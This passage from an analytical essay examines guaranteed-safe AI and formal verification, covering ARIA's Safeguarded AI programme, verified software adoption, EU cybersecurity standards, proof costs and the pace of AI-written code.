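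A good backup can make an AI system easier to prove safe. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simple backup could still bring it to safety. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the system checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks at a constant speed. The backup has to take over once an obstacle is less than 42 metres away. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI driver's judgement, but they have to be right about the brakes, the road surface and the distance to the obstacle.

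### Biology and the definition of harm

Dickson considers the DNA example hopeless, arguing that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single minimal cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann answers that the screening system has to settle a much narrower question. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. For example, 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins would make 30,000 pairs to model. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that a full defence built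 on it is beyond current capabilities.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biology is close to ready for such proofs. Hatfield-Dodds says that researchers don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and compares asking for these proofs to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann's test avoids much of this problem because it covers only cell entry, but for the same reason it leaves out toxins and crop viruses.

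Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. This needs hardly any biology, because the machine only has to compare sequences with the list. It is far more practical, but it doesn't protect against new pathogens.

Harm is even harder to define when it depends on what people believe. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, and that a chatbot's developers can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech. The two sides largely agree here, since Ammann doesn't think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain. Ammann recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, where engineers can specify which states to avoid without defining harm in general.

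Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. Engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in every image.

Retreating to narrow domains limits what the AI can be used for. Ammann wants the scheme to handle AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asked how to build a sound model of psychology, and how much economically valuable work would remain if such AIs could do only tasks with formally verifiable answers. The second question is especially important because companies may not accept a safety method that excludes most of what customers want. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to something fairly general, but gives no figure.

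### Unreliable inputs and unknown machines

Even a perfect model would need data about the current state of the world. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to correct the map's errors.

Ammann answers that a model needs complete data only if it makes exact predictions. If a sensor is accurate to within 2 degrees and reads 45, a proof can assume that the temperature is between 43 and 47. This works well for ordinary measurement errors, but it doesn't help if the sensor has failed or somebody has tampered with it, because the true temperature may then be far outside that range. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, but they list provably reliable sensors among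 the unsolved problems.

Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer can't easily confirm that every wire in a DNA synthesiser matches the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the server at all. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to tie each proof to its system. This narrows the problem to trusting that hardware, which somebody still has to inspect.

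Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because regulators and critics can then challenge each assumption. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

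### How ARIA's programme has changed

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple directed the programme first, and Ammann has since taken over. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

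ARIA has dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the scheme because general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the required abilities. The agency redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

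ARIA then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress disproved this. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with verified software.

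ARIA has so far reported mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and is now developing applications with industrial partners. The main product, an open-source toolkit for AI agents that write models and proofs, was still being built in May 2026. A £20 million call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test the output of each sprint. The programme ends in late 2027.

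### What AI-written proofs make more practical

AI-written proofs help most with the software around a model. Engineers already know how to specify that one program can't read another's memory, and the main obstacle was the labour of proving it. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity is a bet on this kind of work. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes such proofs, but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

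Proof-carrying outputs have also become much more practical, at least for code and mathematics, because the AI that writes a program can often write the proof too. People still have to review the specifications. Ammann's thesis acknowledges that as proofs become more common, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme funds tools to help people examine both.

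Networks that control machines may benefit as well. Suppose a controller has to bring a motor back to its target speed, and at least halves the error x every second. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value or less every second, so the motor must settle at its target speed. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. For more complicated systems, a second network can learn a suitable function, and a verifier checks that it keeps falling from every state in a given range. Finding the function is the hard part, and AI is good at that kind of search. The check still requires neural-network verification, so it works only for networks that verifiers can handle. The guarantee also depends on the motor behaving in a way that matches the model.

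For an AI that acts in the open world, easier proofs help with only one row of the DNA table, the one where the agent supplies a proof. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with theorem proving, but doubted that anything short of superintelligence would help much with modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models and find gaps in them, but wouldn't let AI do the modelling alone, since its mistakes or hidden aims could then enter the model. There is still little evidence on modelling. In the test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, AI-written models often failed to match real software, even though software is far easier to inspect than a cell or a crowd.

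## Whether proof will be used and can keep pace with AI-written code

Making proofs easier to produce will narrow the gap only if people use verified software and the amount of verified code grows at least as fast as the total amount of code. Both are in doubt, because companies have often chosen not to use existing verified programs, and AI writes ordinary code in addition to proofs.

### Why verified software goes unused

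Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol behind HTTPS, but far fewer applications use it than use OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes this partly to the libraries' different sets of functions, which mean programmers would have to rewrite an application to switch. Firefox adopted HACL*, although the style of the generated code was an obstacle.

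Changing requirements are a more lasting problem. The engineering company ABB makes protection and control systems for power and transport networks, using software that several teams wrote over decades. New EU rules require manufacturers to keep updating such products throughout their long lives, but changing a certified safety function can mean certifying it again. According to the seL4 Foundation, ABB has been evaluating seL4 as a way to isolate the certified functions so that engineers can update the rest of the software without affecting them.

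A company that has bought verified code still needs people who can change the code and repair its proofs. Those skills are scarce, and most programmers would struggle even to debug the code. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds an operating system on seL4, told the 2026 seL4 Summit that the remaining obstacles are "largely self-inflicted". Dehnel-Wild's list includes a history of over-promising, tools that are painful to use and barely work together, and a habit of staying in the laboratory instead of supporting customers.

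Buyers also can't easily see what they are paying for. A verified operating system and an unverified one may behave identically in a demonstration, and the word "verified" means little to someone who can't read the specification. libcrux was labeled verified while some of its proofs had never run. If buyers can't tell a thorough proof from a partial one, a company that pays for the thorough one will find it hard to charge more.

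### Regulators and the market

Certification could make the difference visible, but regulators have been reluctant to require proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's description of a panel at the 2026 summit, authorities won't require formal verification until there are enough mature tools, trained people and services, and companies won't invest in those until a requirement creates a market.

One attempt to break the deadlock concerns the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from December 2027. European standards bodies are writing standards for the Act. Following them is voluntary, but authorities will presume that products that meet them comply with the law.

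The operating-system standard originally didn't mention formal verification. June Andronick, who heads both the seL4 Foundation and Proofcraft, argued that this penalised verified products. Their makers would get no credit for a proof and would still have to produce weaker evidence, for example by running a tool that searches the source code for memory errors the proof had already ruled out. Andronick proposed three additions, covering proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and reported in September 2026 that the standard's drafters had accepted all three. (Proofcraft sells verification, so it stands to gain.)

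ETSI's April 2026 draft, *Cybersecurity (CYBER); Cyber Resilience Act (CRA); Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems*, has a demanding definition of functional correctness. The manufacturer must prove all security-relevant source code correct against a formal specification and list the proof's assumptions in enough detail for someone to check them on the real product. This list would help buyers tell a thorough proof from a partial one.

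But the draft doesn't require such a proof. It sorts operating systems into 16 security profiles, from research systems to shared servers. The two lowest-risk profiles have no specific requirements, and the other 14 let the manufacturer choose between a proof and static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for memory errors. Static analysis costs far less, and the manufacturer may suppress its warnings after documenting the remaining risk. Few companies would choose the proof just to meet this standard.

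That draft also keeps part of the penalty Andronick described. Eleven of the profiles have a further requirement, which a manufacturer can meet by doing either of two kinds of memory testing or by using a memory-safe language. A proof isn't one of the options, so the maker of a verified system written in C would still have to do one of the two kinds of testing. ETSI may have changed this since April. Its later draft, *Cyber Security (CYBER); CRA; Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), was open for public enquiry until 25 October.

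Aviation offers a stronger incentive to use proof. Regulators there accept CompCert's theorem in place of certain tests, which saves CompCert's users money.

### When a proof pays

Kleppmann writes that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proof that would eliminate them.

The figures below are illustrative, except for the cost of proof before AI, which is close to seL4's $362 per line. Suppose that proving a 10,000-line component correct would prevent $500,000 in losses over its life, and that users would bear 90% of those losses and the developer 10%. Suppose also that AI then makes the proof 100 times cheaper, but people still have to write and check the specification.

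| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the proof | $3,600,000 | $36,000 |
| Writing and checking the specification | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $3,700,000 | $136,000 |
| Losses prevented for everyone | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Losses prevented for the developer | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Before its cost fell, the proof wasn't worth having. Now it would save everyone together $364,000 more than it cost, but the developer would still lose $86,000 by paying for it. Even a free proof wouldn't change the developer's decision, because the specification alone costs twice what the developer would save.

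The developer's decision could change if a liability law made developers bear at least 27% of the losses, if AI also made specifications cheaper, or if the users paid. If 20 companies share the other $450,000 of losses equally, each could contribute $6,800 and save $22,500. But each would do better if the other 19 paid, which is why widely used open-source libraries often lack funding for this kind of work.

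Losses may also rise. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, told the seL4 Summit that AI analysis of code had gone from producing "annoying AI-slop" in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. If attackers with such tools tripled the losses in the example, the developer's share would be $150,000, enough to justify the cost of the proof.

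How far the cost has fallen is uncertain. The SymCrypt team's figure of a few dollars per line would imply a factor of roughly 100, though it seems to leave out people's time. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates a factor of about 10,000 for mathematics, based on hours of work. An old rule of thumb allowed 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would have needed 132,800 hours of human work, compared with the 17 hours OpenAI's system took.

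That comparison sets hours of human labour against elapsed computer time and leaves out the cost of computing. A reader commenting on Cook's post put that cost at $1–2 million, enough to pay mathematicians for about 10,000 hours, which would make the saving closer to tenfold. The commenter gave no source for the figure, and Cook's factor of 20 is a guess. Still, a company deciding whether to pay for a proof needs to compare the costs in money.

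### How fast the code is growing

AI has also multiplied the code that somebody might want to verify. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, reported on the October filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reported from the amended version that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024.

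This evidence comes from one company, which sells the tool, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful software. Studies of earlier AI tools found much smaller effects on programmers' output. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites one that found a 56% speed-up and another that found a 19% slowdown. But even if only a small part of the 45-fold increase ends up in products, that part is still large by the standards of verification.

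Suppose each line of proof now costs a hundredth of what it did, and a company has 45 times as much code to verify. If the code consists of independent parts, the bill falls to 45% of what it was. If the code is a single tightly connected system whose proof grows with the square of its size, the proof becomes 45², or 2,025, times as long, and the bill rises to about 20 times what it was.

People's reading time is an even tighter limit. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. The engineer would have to check about 750 lines of specification a day at SymCrypt's ratio of specification to code, and about 2,500 at seL4's. Only general properties, such as never crashing, avoid this problem.

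New code has an advantage over old code because AI can write it with proof in mind. An agent can use a language designed for verification, keep modules separate and write the proof alongside the program, without untangling decades of earlier decisions. Kleppmann also expects the growing volume of AI-written code to increase demand for proof, since the alternative is for people to review it all. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, likewise suggests that generating code has become easy and that verifying it is now one of the main challenges.

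### How the forecasts have fared

On 8 December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering "in the foreseeable future". A year later, much of the reasoning has held up. Proofs have become much easier to produce, and more of the difficulty now lies in specifications. But Kleppmann was too confident about proof checkers, writing that it was virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one. Seven months after the prediction, somebody published an invalid proof that Lean's kernel accepted.

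Kleppmann's main prediction hasn't come true yet. In September 2026 the seL4 Summit panel still described formal verification as an innovation "not yet widely used". He gave no date or threshold, so nobody can say it has failed either. He also expected culture to become the limiting factor, and the slow progress of regulators and buyers fits that.

Kleppmann also imagined programmers writing only specifications and never looking at the code, just as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces. An engineer with a doctorate in formal proof tried this for the software company Tweag (2026). The engineer found the model's ability to write proofs very promising, but wasn't convinced that generating most of a program from a tight specification is a good or efficient way to work. The engineer acknowledged that this was a single small project.

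In April 2025, Heiser doubted in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that automated proof would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. That doubt was about solvers, not language models that write interactive proofs, and it still looks right for solvers with human helpers.

AI agents have since blurred the distinction, because they can write the hints too. The AI-written implementation of TLS 1.3 is in F*, which relies on a solver. It may be the closest thing to a counterexample, but we can't tell from its length whether its specification is as complex as seL4's.

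In the same post, Heiser made the broader forecast that nothing really like seL4 would become much cheaper to verify soon. The fairest test of that forecast would be to give AI agents a new kernel's C code and specification, without any existing invariants or lemmas, and record what the proof costs.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes a numerical forecast. The paper is undated, but its newest evidence is from 2025. It assumes that verification effort grows with the square of code size, starting from 20 person-years for seL4's 10,000 lines, and calculates how large a program could be verified in 7,500 person-years, which is one estimate of all the work that had gone into Linux by 2008.

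| AI speed-up | Largest program that 7,500 person-years could verify |
|---|---|
| None | About 190,000 lines |
| 10 times | About 610,000 lines |
| 100 times | About 1.9 million lines |

Linux now has about 40 million lines, and by the same formula it would take 3.2 million person-years even with a hundredfold speed-up.

According to the post, a speed-up of 3 to 10 times was most plausible over the next few years, unless somebody made a major effort to do better. That already looks too low for the SymCrypt proofs, although that team's tools and experience had also improved. Category Labs' guess of at least a fourfold saving is within the range. The post also named zlib as a suitable target, and Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib code correct in 2026. The post's advice to stay well below 500,000 lines still stands for functional correctness, since no one has yet proved a connected program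 of that size correct.

### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* discussed projects that could demonstrate provable safety, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, offered in the comments to bet against the lock, staking $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. At those odds, Goldhaber's side is worth taking if its chance of winning is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

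Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified lock design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three working copies exist. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or if no credible attempts take place, both give half their stakes to charity.

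The bet remains open, with its first deadline at the end of December 2026. A win for Hatfield-Dodds would be weak evidence about whether such proofs are possible, because Hatfield-Dodds would also win if nobody tried. In the discussion of the bet's terms, one commenter asked whether a custom-built device that did something surprising but harmless to the lock would count as picking it, and another replied that defining "pick a lock" was a large part of the problem.

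### What would show that the gap is narrowing

Lines of proof are a bad measure of progress, since AI can produce almost any number of them. Several other measures would be more useful.

| Measure | Starting point | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deployed code with a functional correctness proof | Substantial in cryptography, very small elsewhere | The share rises while the total amount of code grows |
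| Largest connected specification that engineers have proved a program against | 4,900 lines for seL4 in 2009 | Much longer ones, with evidence that people have reviewed them |
| Human review per verified component | A few days per algorithm for SymCrypt | Less time, without more mistakes in specifications |
| Human time to repair a proof after a change | From 2–3 days to 2 person-years for seL4 | Repairs keep up with ordinary development |

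The share of code that is verified is hard to interpret because it can fall despite impressive progress in verification. If verified code grew tenfold while all code grew 45-fold, the share would fall by more than three-quarters. The share also depends on whether one counts lines of code or how much the code is used. Fiat-Crypto's routines are a tiny part of a browser, but they probably serve nearly all browsers' secure connections. Proofs that a program never crashes should be counted separately, because including them would suggest that much more software is correct than anyone has shown.

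The time it takes to repair proofs after code changes may be the best early sign of whether proof can keep pace, because a proof about last month's version doesn't cover today's. If a team makes ten changes a week and each needs one person-day of proof repair, two people can keep up. If AI raises the number of changes to 450 a week, the team needs 90 people, or it has to cut the human time for each repair to about 11 minutes so that two people are still enough.
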